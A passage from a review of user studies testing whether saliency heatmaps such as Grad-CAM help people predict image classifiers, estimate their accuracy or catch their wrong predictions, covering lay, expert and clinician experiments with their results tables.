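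It is less clear what the workers were responding to. Guided Backpropagation alone produced most of the effect, although it fails the weight-scrambling test, as does Guided Grad-CAM. Workers may simply have preferred the cleaner picture. AlexNet's first layer has much larger filters than VGG-16's and moves them in bigger steps, which may make its fine-grained maps look rougher. With only one pair of networks, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a network's accuracy from the effect of how its maps look.

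The experiment also did not include plain Grad-CAM, the version most people use. Because every prediction was correct, the experiment cannot show whether the maps would have made anyone suspicious of a wrong one. Selvaraju and colleagues aim for "appropriate trust", which requires people to trust correct predictions and be suspicious of wrong ones.

In a second experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 workers maps of photographs that contained two kinds of object, and asked which one each map was meant to explain. The experiment used 360 maps, with nine answers collected for each. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation. Adding Grad-CAM made the maps more specific to one class, but 61% is a modest result, because guessing between two objects would be right half the time. An older method, Deconvolution, also did better than Guided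 Backpropagation, even though Selvaraju and colleagues found the Guided Backpropagation maps more attractive.

### Predicting what the model will do

A more demanding test is to ask people to predict a model's output on a new image, which they should be able to do if they have learned from heatmaps how the model works. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues gave this task to 64 people with a technical background. Participants had to say whether a VGG-16 that detects 20 kinds of object would detect a cat (or, in half the trials, a horse) in each of 14 photographs.

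With each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones and the model's results for them. In six of these the model had found the animal, in three it had missed it, and in three it had reported an animal that wasn't there. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for the 12 examples, made with LRP, but nobody saw a heatmap for the original photograph. Each correct answer earned a bonus of £0.50.

Participants with heatmaps predicted the model's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photograph in 14. Their confidence was no higher. The result looks even weaker because the model reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71%. Participants had no way of knowing this, however.

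The model's errors were the hardest to predict. Across all groups, participants predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, but only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. They expected the model to be right on 67.3% of the photographs, but it was right on 42.9%. Participants who saw heatmaps still predicted fewer than half of the errors of either kind. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that the map for a missed cat usually highlights very little, so it cannot show which feature the model failed to find.

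Heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the model used. Among those who saw heatmaps, 83.9% of the features listed were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline, compared with 54.6% among those who didn't. People without heatmaps mentioned colour and background more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may draw attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast, that can affect the output but have no location to highlight.

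Heatmaps can make people worse at predicting a classifier's mistakes. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told online workers that a classifier had mislabelled a photograph, gave them the correct label, and asked them to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. In the better controlled of two experiments, separate groups judged the same 200 photographs, and workers were right 73% of the time without heatmaps and 63% with them. Accuracy fell similarly in the first experiment, from 81% to 73%.

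In the second experiment, workers' accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when the classifier had confused two things that look alike, and by the same amount when the object's surroundings had caused the error. Shen and Huang drew the four false options at random from ImageNet's classes, so a look-alike was probably easy to spot without the maps, which may only have distracted people. Workers also saw five maps at once, made with three methods including Grad-CAM, and a single Grad-CAM map might have lowered accuracy less.

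### Why usefulness varies with the task

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) is the most informative of these studies because it varied the task and used two comparison groups. The researchers recruited 1,150 online workers and, after screening, analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks. Each worker studied three batches of five example images with the model's predictions. After each batch, they predicted the model's answers for seven new images.

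Workers saw heatmaps only with the examples. If the maps had also appeared in the test, workers could have scored perfectly using a map that merely gave away the prediction, without learning how the model works. One comparison group saw the examples and predictions with no map. The other saw a map of visually striking areas, computed without the model, to check whether an overlay of any kind would make people pay more attention.

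In the first task, a network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot separate by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard ResNet-50 often confuses. In both animal tasks, the model was wrong on half of the images, so a worker who named the animal correctly every time would have matched the model only half the time. The table shows the percentage of the model's answers that workers predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests.

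| Shown with the examples | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Prediction and a map that ignores the model | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Prediction and plain gradients | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Prediction and SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Prediction and Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM was the best of six methods at revealing that the husky network relied on the background, improving results by 21 points over predictions alone. This is strong evidence that lay people can learn something true about a model from a heatmap. In the leaf task, Grad-CAM's gain of seven points was not statistically significant, but the gains from plain gradients and SmoothGrad were. None of the six methods helped in the fox task. Maps that did not depend on the model did not really help in any task, so the gains came from what the other maps showed.

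Colin and colleagues explain the failure on foxes by arguing that heatmaps show which regions a model uses but not which features in those regions matter. Highlighted snow reveals the husky network's rule, but highlighted ears reveal little about the fox network's, since both species have ears. To support this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps were less useful where the regions were more alike. The explanation is convincing, and it fits the heavy overlap between Grad-CAM maps for similar classes. But three tasks with one pair of classes each are weak evidence for a general rule.

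In the same experiment, deletion scores did not predict which maps would be useful. In the husky and leaf tasks, some of the methods with the best scores helped people least, so either faithfulness matters little to users or the deletion test measures it badly.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this ambiguity by using a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes based on one stretch of each curve. Because they knew which stretch it used, they could draw heatmaps that overlapped with it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps at only one of these levels, practised on 20 curves with feedback, and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

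People predicted less accurately with the 70% and 55% heatmaps than with perfect ones. The 55% maps were no worse than the 70% maps, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Faithfulness therefore matters to users, but a slightly higher score on a faithfulness benchmark may not help them. Even with perfect heatmaps, only some participants did much better than chance. Baer and colleagues used curves so that participants could not rely on recognising an object. This removes a confound, but the thresholds may differ for photographs.

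### Estimating how accurate a model is

A buyer or an auditor may care less about single predictions than about how often a model is right. Kares and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people estimate this for a ResNet-50. The 166 participants were graduates in information and communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they looked at three photographs with their heatmaps and estimated what percentage of that class the network classifies correctly. They then predicted which of six further photographs it would get right.

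| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong forecasts for single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Trust in the classifier, from 1 to 5 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than LIME or Guided Backpropagation, and to fewer wrong forecasts than LIME. Trust did not differ significantly between the methods, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in performance. Kares and colleagues had expected Guided Backpropagation to do best on both.

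The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it ranks three methods but cannot show that any of them helped. The error rates give reason to doubt that they did. A ResNet-50 classifies roughly three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the photographs in the experiment were typical, a participant who ignored the heatmaps and always answered "right" would have been wrong about 25% of the time, a lower error rate than that of any group.

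Presentation may also explain part of Grad-CAM's lead. Its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint in the LIME maps and absent from the Guided Backpropagation maps. Kares and colleagues tried to compensate by placing the original photograph directly above every map.

Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures. Kares and colleagues suggest that it may therefore suit regulatory audits, where faithfulness matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. Guided Backpropagation's failure in the scrambling test is a strong argument against this suggestion.

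The measures were also poor predictors of how well people did. For two of the three methods, people's accuracy estimates were better when the maps had better deletion scores, contrary to what Colin and colleagues' results would suggest. But with Grad-CAM and LIME, people made better estimates for classes whose maps changed more when the image changed slightly, which researchers usually consider a flaw.

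### How the look of a map affects judgement

Some researchers have measured "trust" by asking people which map they prefer. In *Grad-CAM++* (2017), 13 people compared that method's maps with Grad-CAM's for 250 photographs and chose the one that best described the object. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69 and Grad-CAM 56.08, and in about a third of cases the maps were too similar to separate. The paper concludes that the new maps inspire greater trust in the model. But both sets of maps explained the same VGG-16 model, so its reliability was the same in either case. *SS-CAM* (2020) uses a similar measure of trust, with ten people and six maps per photograph.

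Such choices depend partly on how a program displays the map. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps captured an object in a photograph. They picked maps that fitted the object imperfectly. For each of 60 photographs, participants saw nine versions of the same map with different display settings, such as the level below which the program hides the heat, and selected all that seemed to fit. One group saw coloured heatmaps, another saw contour lines, and a third saw masks that show or hide each pixel.

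On average, people accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when a map covered too much and 2.4 when it covered too little. For maps that covered too much, they accepted 3.9 versions as heatmaps and 4.2 as contours, but only 2.6 as masks. They also preferred concentrated heat to heat scattered over the picture. A designer can thus make an explanation look better or worse without changing the model or the underlying values.

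The tolerance for excess heat probably favours Grad-CAM, and may help explain why Draelos and Carin's crowd workers rated its maps above HiResCAM's. Zhao and colleagues measured only whether a map seems to fit the object, so these preferences don't show whether the maps are faithful to the model.

The training method also changes how a model's heatmaps look. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. They also tested a version of adversarial training that blurs some of the network's feature maps. Both adversarial methods produced cleaner gradient maps than ordinary training.

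Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision viewed the maps and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the explanation made them trust the model's classification. The images came from Fashion-MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The table also gives each network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training | Accuracy on Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Average trust rating |
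|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 90.9% | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 79.9% | 80.5% | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 80.8% | 3.14 |

The students gave the lowest trust ratings to the networks that were about ten points more accurate, whereas people comparing VGG-16 and AlexNet favoured the more accurate network. A preference for one network's maps therefore does not reliably show which network makes fewer mistakes. The students misjudged the networks despite their experience in the field, although they rated one map at a time and had no accuracy figures.

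The adversarially trained networks did better on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool them, classifying about 54% correctly, compared with 5% for the ordinary network. But the rating task gave the students no information about this. Their ratings did not follow faithfulness either. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training barely changed the faithfulness score on a pixel-removal test, from 0.22 to 0.21. Bhusal and colleagues quote students who called the ordinary network's maps too noisy, which suggests that the students were judging how the maps looked.

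### Predicting a model and using it well

Someone who can predict a model's answer may still be unable to tell whether it is correct. In Colin and colleagues' leaf task, workers who had studied SmoothGrad maps predicted 85% of the network's answers, but probably few of them knew the two plant families. If the network had mislabelled a leaf, they might well have predicted the wrong label without noticing the mistake. In the husky task, by contrast, anyone who had worked out that the network relies on the background could also see that it would mislabel a husky standing in the snow, because most people can recognise a husky.

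*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a bird classifier, scores participants separately on identifying the bird and on predicting the model's answer. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's answer, even when the model is wrong. A participant can therefore identify the bird but fail to predict the model's mistake, or predict the mistake without knowing the bird.

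Predicting a model's output accurately doesn't prove that a person understands the model. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the simulated AI well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used. A person's mistaken rule can give correct predictions while it agrees with the model's real rule, then fail on a new kind of image.

In everyday use, people see the model's answer and decide whether to accept it, but none of these experiments tested that decision. Being able to predict the model's answers is more useful to a hospital deciding which patients to use it for than to these users. The hospital's decision depends mostly on knowing where the model will fail, and in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, people with heatmaps predicted failures less often than they would have by chance.

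## Experiments on whether people accept wrong predictions shown with heatmaps

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested most directly whether people accept a classifier's wrong answers. Participants saw a photograph with a classifier's label and its confidence in that label, and said whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap. Participants overrelied on the classifier when they answered "yes" to a wrong label.

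### Accepting or rejecting a label

The classifier was a ResNet-34 that labels about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Of the 320 lay participants, 161 judged ordinary ImageNet photographs and 159 judged photographs of dogs, which the classifier had sorted into 120 breeds. Each person worked with only one kind of help, and each kind had at least 30 users. One group saw the label and confidence alone. The other groups also saw one of the following:

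- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the class score high when the rest of the image is hidden
- a map that marks the most eye-catching object without consulting the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that most resembled the photograph, judging by the classifier's own late feature maps

Before every question, all participants read a short definition of the predicted label and saw three random training examples of it, so the similar images could help only if they added something to those examples. Nguyen and colleagues also mixed in ten clear-cut labels as an attention check and kept only people who got all ten right on ImageNet, or at least eight on dogs. The results therefore exclude careless users, who may well accept more errors.

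For each dataset, the researchers used 150 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, 150 that it had labelled wrongly, and 150 adversarial images, to which they had added faint noise that made the classifier mislabel them. The classifier was therefore wrong on two thirds of the images, far more often than in normal use. The table gives the results for ImageNet, and its last two columns leave out the adversarial images.

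| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct judgements, all images | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 85.6% | 39.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 89.1% | 40.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 86.7% | 39.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.06% | 83.8% | 39.6% |
| Three similar training images | 76.08% | 89.3% | 36.7% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference to overall accuracy, and people shown it did about as well as people shown a map that did not depend on the classifier. The differences between the three kinds of map were not significant. People shown similar images did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the map that did not depend on the classifier.

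The two right-hand columns show why the average barely changed. Grad-CAM users accepted 3.5 percentage points more of the right labels, but also 1.4 points more of the wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates widened slightly, from 46.4 to 48.5 points, so Grad-CAM did not make people noticeably more gullible on these photographs. It didn't help them catch errors either, since they accepted about four in ten wrong labels with or without it.

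One test image suggests why. The classifier had labelled a bee-eater, a colourful bird, as a "lorikeet" with 20% confidence. The Grad-CAM map marked the bird, as it would have for a correct label. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often mark the main object whether or not the classifier is right. The similar images showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, which gave people a reason to reject the label.

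The localization scores that researchers often use to rank heatmaps were poor predictors of people's accuracy. For correctly labelled images, Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three measures of how well the heatmap fitted a box drawn around the object. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases.

### Why heatmaps did better on natural photographs

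A second analysis of the same answers looks much kinder to heatmaps. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how accurate people would be on ImageNet as it normally comes, without adversarial images and with the usual share of errors. They had sorted the natural photographs into six groups of 50, according to whether the label was right and how far the confidence score pointed the right way. "Easy" photographs were those with right labels given with a confidence of at least 0.8, or wrong ones given with less than 0.3. "Hard" ones were the reverse, and "medium" ones had a confidence around 0.5. The estimate is a weighted sum:

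estimated accuracy = Σ_g R_g × Acc_g

where Acc_g is people's accuracy on group g and R_g is that group's share of the original collection.

By this measure, people shown only confidence scores judged 84.79% of labels correctly, and people shown heatmaps judged up to 88.77% correctly, with Grad-CAM the best of the three maps. The classifier alone reached 80.79% when it accepted labels with a confidence of at least 0.55 and rejected the rest, a threshold tuned to give the best result. This figure is different from the classifier's accuracy at naming objects.

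The two analyses differ because they give different weight to photographs that the classifier gets right with high confidence. These make up one ninth of the images in the balanced set but most of the original collection. Grad-CAM also helped most on these photographs. Nguyen and colleagues report that people with confidence scores alone accepted 92.2% of the classifier's labels for them, while people with Grad-CAM accepted 98.0%. Given the published shares of easy, medium and hard photographs, this group must account for at least 3.4 of the 4 percentage points that Grad-CAM gained.

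So the gain comes almost entirely from accepting obvious right answers. On wrong labels, Grad-CAM users were one point worse than people without a map on easy photographs, one point better on medium ones and three points worse on hard ones. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies, Müller (2024) similarly reports that heatmaps usually helped people judge images only when the prediction was correct.

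Reporting the gain to two decimal places also overstates its precision. Each group gave about 100 answers on the easy, correctly labelled photographs, and people wrongly rejected roughly eight labels without a map and two with Grad-CAM. Reweighting turned this difference of six answers into most of a four-point improvement. The map that ignores the classifier also seemed to help on natural photographs. All three kinds of map put people about 6 to 8 points above the threshold rule, compared with 4 points for confidence scores alone. If the map that ignores the classifier provides a good part of the benefit, that part cannot come from understanding the classifier. The map may simply help people find the object.

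A small improvement on ordinary photographs would still be useful if it is real. Rejecting correct predictions also lowers accuracy, and people have many chances to do so when a classifier is usually right. But helping people accept correct predictions is different from helping them notice mistakes, which is what they hope heatmaps will do.

### Dog breeds, manipulated images and experts

Few lay people can tell 120 dog breeds apart, and all five groups accepted more than half of the wrong labels on the dog photographs. The columns are the same as before.

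| Shown with the label and confidence | Correct judgements, all images | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61.71% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 60.56% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 56.67% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 61.67% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
| Three similar training images | 57.20% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

People were significantly less accurate when shown Extremal Perturbation heatmaps, or images similar to the one being classified, than when shown confidence scores alone or the map that ignores the classifier. No other difference was significant, including Grad-CAM's one-point deficit. The paper's abstract says that heatmaps hurt performance on dogs, which holds for Extremal Perturbation but is not established for Grad-CAM.

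People accepted wrong breeds most often when the classifier was confident. When its confidence was at least 0.8, people who saw only the score accepted 74% of the wrong labels, and Grad-CAM users accepted 80%. These figures are again based on about 100 answers per group.

Similar images helped on ImageNet and hurt on dogs, probably because people in both cases used them to compare the photograph with the predicted class. The error is easy to see this way when the classifier calls a bee-eater a lorikeet. But when it mistakes a Bernese mountain dog for a Gordon setter, another black and tan breed, the similar images look like confirmation to anyone who doesn't know the breeds. When the results are reweighted to natural dog photographs, however, people shown similar images score 82.88%, against 81.14% for the threshold rule. People shown confidence scores or heatmaps did worse than the rule.

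The adversarial images showed the same contrast between ImageNet and dogs. On ImageNet, heatmaps helped people reject the false labels as well as confidence scores did, or slightly better, and people did best when shown similar images, at 75.07%. On dogs, people did best with confidence scores alone, and adding any kind of explanation tended to make them agree with the false label. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a heatmap often covers a large part of the dog's body and doesn't pick out a feature that would identify the breed.

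To test whether people who understand heatmaps use them better, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The five who used Grad-CAM judged 68.00% of labels correctly, while the six who used similar images judged 76.67% correctly. Accuracy also varied more among the Grad-CAM users, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points compared with 3.0.

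The groups had only five and six people, so this result is only suggestive. Nobody in the expert study worked with confidence scores alone, so we can't tell from it whether Grad-CAM helped or hindered the experts. But the results don't support the idea that lay users failed to benefit only because they didn't know how to read the maps, and knowing how Grad-CAM works doesn't teach anyone what a bee-eater looks like.

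### What a heatmap shows when the label is hidden

People in these experiments could often judge a label from the photograph alone. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) prevented this in *HIVE* by hiding the class names, so participants had only the photograph and the explanation. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, 950 people in all, to test Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet is a classifier that builds its heatmap from small patches, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the photograph with parts of training images. Some studies used ImageNet, and others used a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

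In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Across the four methods and two collections, they believed about 60% of the wrong predictions. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct class. Their pooled accuracy was about 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

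Grad-CAM's results differ from these pooled figures and depend a good deal on the dataset and on whether the model was right. In a variant of the distinction task, participants also had to pick the class the model had predicted.

| Grad-CAM only | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions believed | 72.4% | 70.8% |
| Wrong predictions believed | 67.2% | 55.2% |
| Correct class picked from four, model right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
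| Correct class picked from four, model wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Model's prediction picked from four, model right | 69.2% | 48.0% |
| Model's prediction picked from four, model wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

With birds, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. The gap was only 5.2 percentage points, compared with 15.6 on ImageNet. In the four-way choice, people picked the correct bird 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is about what guessing would give.

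The last row helps to explain the drop. Even when the model was wrong about a bird, people could identify its prediction more than half the time. They could therefore learn something from the maps about which class the model had predicted, but little about whether that prediction was correct. Someone who picks the class with the most convincing map will tend to choose the model's answer, even when it is wrong.

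Kim and colleagues interpret the high rate of belief in wrong predictions as confirmation bias, which they think explanations encourage. The experiment does not fully support this interpretation because it had no group without explanations, and workers may have been inclined to believe a computer's predictions anyway. Such a group would have had nothing to judge by, since the labels were hidden. HIVE does show that Grad-CAM maps for right and wrong predictions look too similar for lay people to tell apart reliably.

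Participants nevertheless valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would choose it over one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. It seems odd that participants would give up more accuracy for explanations when mistakes are more serious. They rated their understanding of the methods at about 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and at 3.5 once they learned how they had scored.

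In Shen and Huang's experiments, heatmaps made workers worse overall at guessing a classifier's wrong label. For two kinds of error, workers were slightly more accurate with heatmaps in each experiment, by between 1 and 6 points, but the differences were not significant. In one kind, the classifier had relied on only part of an object, such as a restaurant dome that resembled a rickshaw's canopy. In the other, it had labelled a different object in the picture. Heatmaps ought to help most with these errors, because they show location and the classifier's mistake was one of location.

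### Good, bad and random maps

If people use heatmaps to decide when to rely on a model, a map that marks the wrong things should make them rely on it less. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 online participants who guessed ages from photographs of faces. The model's numerical estimates were about as good as people's, beating earlier human guesses on 46.9% of the photographs.

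All the groups that saw a prediction got it from the same model, but the maps came from different sources. Most of the maps were made with Integrated Gradients. The good maps explained the model that made the predictions, and mostly marked the eyes and lines on the face. The bad maps explained a second model, trained on photographs whose background brightness had been tied to the person's age, and often marked the wall behind the face. The random maps were coloured blobs near the edge of the picture, unrelated to the face or any model.

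| Help | Average error, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Prediction only | 8.4 |
| Prediction and good map | 8.0 |
| Prediction and bad map | 8.5 |
| Prediction and random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the model's prediction reduced people's error by more than a year and a half, and adding any of the three maps did not change the error significantly. The differences between the maps were not significant either, though their order was the one expected if heatmaps help. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so a large effect is unlikely. When the model was called "Pat" and people saw a picture of a friendly robot, their average error was 8.0 years, the same as with the good maps.

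Chu and colleagues also measured reliance, which they call trust, as the distance between a person's guess and the model's. Bad and random maps did not significantly reduce reliance, even on photographs where the model's estimate was poor. But the results are uncertain enough that random maps could have moved people's guesses almost a year and a half further from the model's.

Some participants noticed that the maps were wrong but used the predictions anyway. One wrote that the model did badly at recognising faces but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Every group saw predictions from the good model, so participants lost no accuracy by ignoring a random map. The experiment shows that people rely on a model only a little less when its maps are bad, but not that they would have guessed better by relying on it much less. Participants also rated how easy the explanations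 were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, giving the good maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71.

A summary of what the model had learned seemed more useful than individual maps. Chu and colleagues showed one group no predictions but told them that the important regions were the eyes, lines anywhere on the face, and then the nose and mouth. This group's error fell by 1.2 years, compared with 1.8 years for people who received the predictions. Good maps shown without a prediction had little effect.

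### Experiments that found a benefit

The best evidence on the other side comes from an Austrian study of mushroom picking. Participants decided which mushrooms were safe to pick, using a mock phone app that identified them from photographs. The basic version listed likely species with percentages and marked each as edible or poisonous. An extended version added a Grad-CAM map and, for each species, the most similar training image.

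In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) reported a first experiment with 410 participants, in which people with the extended app made better decisions and had more appropriate levels of trust. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, the team's own account of the project, reports that decisions also improved among 328 visitors to an art festival, who hunted for model mushrooms in an artificial forest. Not all of the earlier findings about trust were repeated. The effect on decisions is worth taking seriously because it appeared in two such different settings, but neither experiment could separate the effects of the two explanations.

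Visitors said they had mostly looked at the similar images and found Grad-CAM hard to use. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, then gave 501 people either no explanation or only one kind. Similar images improved decisions the most, and the researchers conclude that Grad-CAM may be less useful to ordinary users than expected. This result agrees with the ImageNet results of Nguyen and colleagues, and makes it likely that the similar images caused most of the effect in the two earlier experiments.

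The mushroom experiments also suggest that explanations of all kinds work best when they give people a reason to doubt a wrong prediction or trust a right one. A Grad-CAM map that highlights the undergrowth but not the mushroom would be a reason for doubt. The researchers chose the photographs by hand to include some explanations that looked reassuring and others that looked suspicious. In practice, how much Grad-CAM helps depends on how often its maps look suspicious when the model is wrong but not when it is right. HIVE's results suggest that this happens too rarely to help much.

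### Heatmaps can also lower trust

Heatmaps don't always make people think better of a model. In *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023) showed Grad-CAM maps, which they called "AI attention", to people who judged whether a body was obese or a face drowsy. They first asked 129 people to rate how well the maps explained the AI's judgement, then selected 50 clear and 50 unclear maps for each task. In the main experiment, 209 participants judged 50 images each. Some saw the AI's answer and accepted or rejected it, while others decided in advance whether to hand the image to the AI.

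In the drowsiness task, which was harder, showing a map lowered trust among people who accepted or rejected the AI's answers, while a clearer map raised it. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that people look for a justification when they can't easily tell how good the AI is, and lose trust if the map doesn't supply one.

The finding that merely displaying a map lowers trust may not hold for clear maps. The statistical model has one term for whether a map was present and another for how clear it was, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first term therefore estimates the effect of a map with a clarity of 0, which no participant saw. The effect of a real map is the sum of the two terms, which could be small or even positive for a clear map.

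According to the same statistical model, people in the drowsiness task who rated the AI as more reliable and competent were less likely to follow it. Maehigashi and colleagues wonder whether this happened because participants had been told that the AI would learn from their answers, and those who trusted it wanted to teach it. A trust questionnaire alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of reliance in this task. The researchers did not report separately how often people accepted wrong answers, so the experiment can't be used to assess overreliance.

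Newer studies have mostly gone back to asking people which heatmaps they prefer. In *AIM* (2025), 107 people compared Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary network with maps from one trained to ignore irrelevant parts of the image. They preferred the second network's maps in 70.7% of 2,675 comparisons. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked 43 people which of four heatmaps, one of them from Grad-CAM, gave the clearest and most accurate explanation. Neither task required participants to accept or reject a prediction. There appear to be no direct replications of Nguyen and colleagues or of HIVE with current classifiers, even though these make fewer and perhaps subtler errors.

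### Task difficulty, knowledge and the share of errors

None of these experiments clearly shows that Grad-CAM on its own helps people reject wrong predictions. The results vary on whether heatmaps are harmless, mildly helpful or harmful, and differences between the tasks probably explain much of this variation.

How hard the images are to classify seems to matter most. When shown only confidence scores, participants in Nguyen and colleagues' study rejected 61% of the wrong labels on ordinary photographs and 42% on photographs of dogs, a far larger difference than any heatmap made. Anyone who knows what a teapot looks like can reject a wrong "teapot" label without help, but seeing that the classifier used the head is little help to someone who can't tell two breeds of setter apart.

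Task difficulty is hard to separate from knowledge, because dog breeds are difficult for people who don't know them. Comparing people with different knowledge on the same task might help, but the differences were small. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants before each question whether they knew the class. On ImageNet, accuracy was higher for known classes than for unknown ones, by 3.2 points with confidence scores alone and by 0.5 points with Grad-CAM. On dogs, the difference was under half a point both for the group shown only confidence scores and for the Grad-CAM group. Leichtmann and colleagues found that neither knowledge of mushrooms nor knowledge of AI affected performance. However, claiming to know a breed is a weak measure of expertise, and probably few of these participants were experts on dogs or mushrooms. People with professional knowledge of the images might respond differently.

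As in the invented example of 100 images, a different share of wrong predictions can reverse a result. With Extremal Perturbation on natural dog photographs, people accepted 3.9 points more of the right labels than with confidence scores alone, but also 9.2 points more of the wrong ones. If w is the share of wrong labels, the change in accuracy is

3.9 × (1 − w) − 9.2 × w

The change in accuracy is zero when w, the share of wrong labels, is about 0.3. The map would lower accuracy by 2.7 points in an experiment where half of the labels are wrong, and raise it by 2.6 points in one where a tenth are wrong. In both experiments, it would make people worse at telling right labels from wrong ones.

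The calculation assumes that people accept the same proportion of right labels, and the same proportion of wrong ones, however often the classifier fails. But people may become suspicious if it gets every second image wrong, or stop checking if it gets only one in a hundred wrong. Nguyen and colleagues gave feedback on only five practice questions, so their participants had little chance to learn how often the classifier was wrong. People who work with the same classifier every day would have much more chance to learn this.

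## Experiments with doctors and radiographers

Doctors and radiographers (who take X-rays and sometimes interpret them) know healthy and diseased tissue better than most people in the dog-breed experiment knew setters. If a model predicts pneumonia but its heatmap highlights a patch of lung that looks healthy to a radiologist, she has a reason to reject the prediction. So if heatmaps help anyone catch errors, they should help clinicians more than lay people. Researchers have tested this with brain scans, chest X-rays, X-rays of arms and hands, and images of moles. In studies that measured the effects of the prediction and the heatmap separately, the prediction usually changed clinicians' accuracy far more.

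### What the explanation adds to the prediction

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describe an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans of the brain, first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. On average, the prediction gave each neurosurgeon about 1.3 more correct answers over the 25 scans. The heatmap added another 0.2, which was not statistically significant.

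Ud Din and colleagues cite the rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect on diagnosis, but 5.2 of those six points came from the AI's prediction, before the heatmap was added. The remaining 0.8 points may be partly due to practice, because the neurosurgeons always saw the heatmap last. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether they accepted more or fewer of the AI's wrong predictions.

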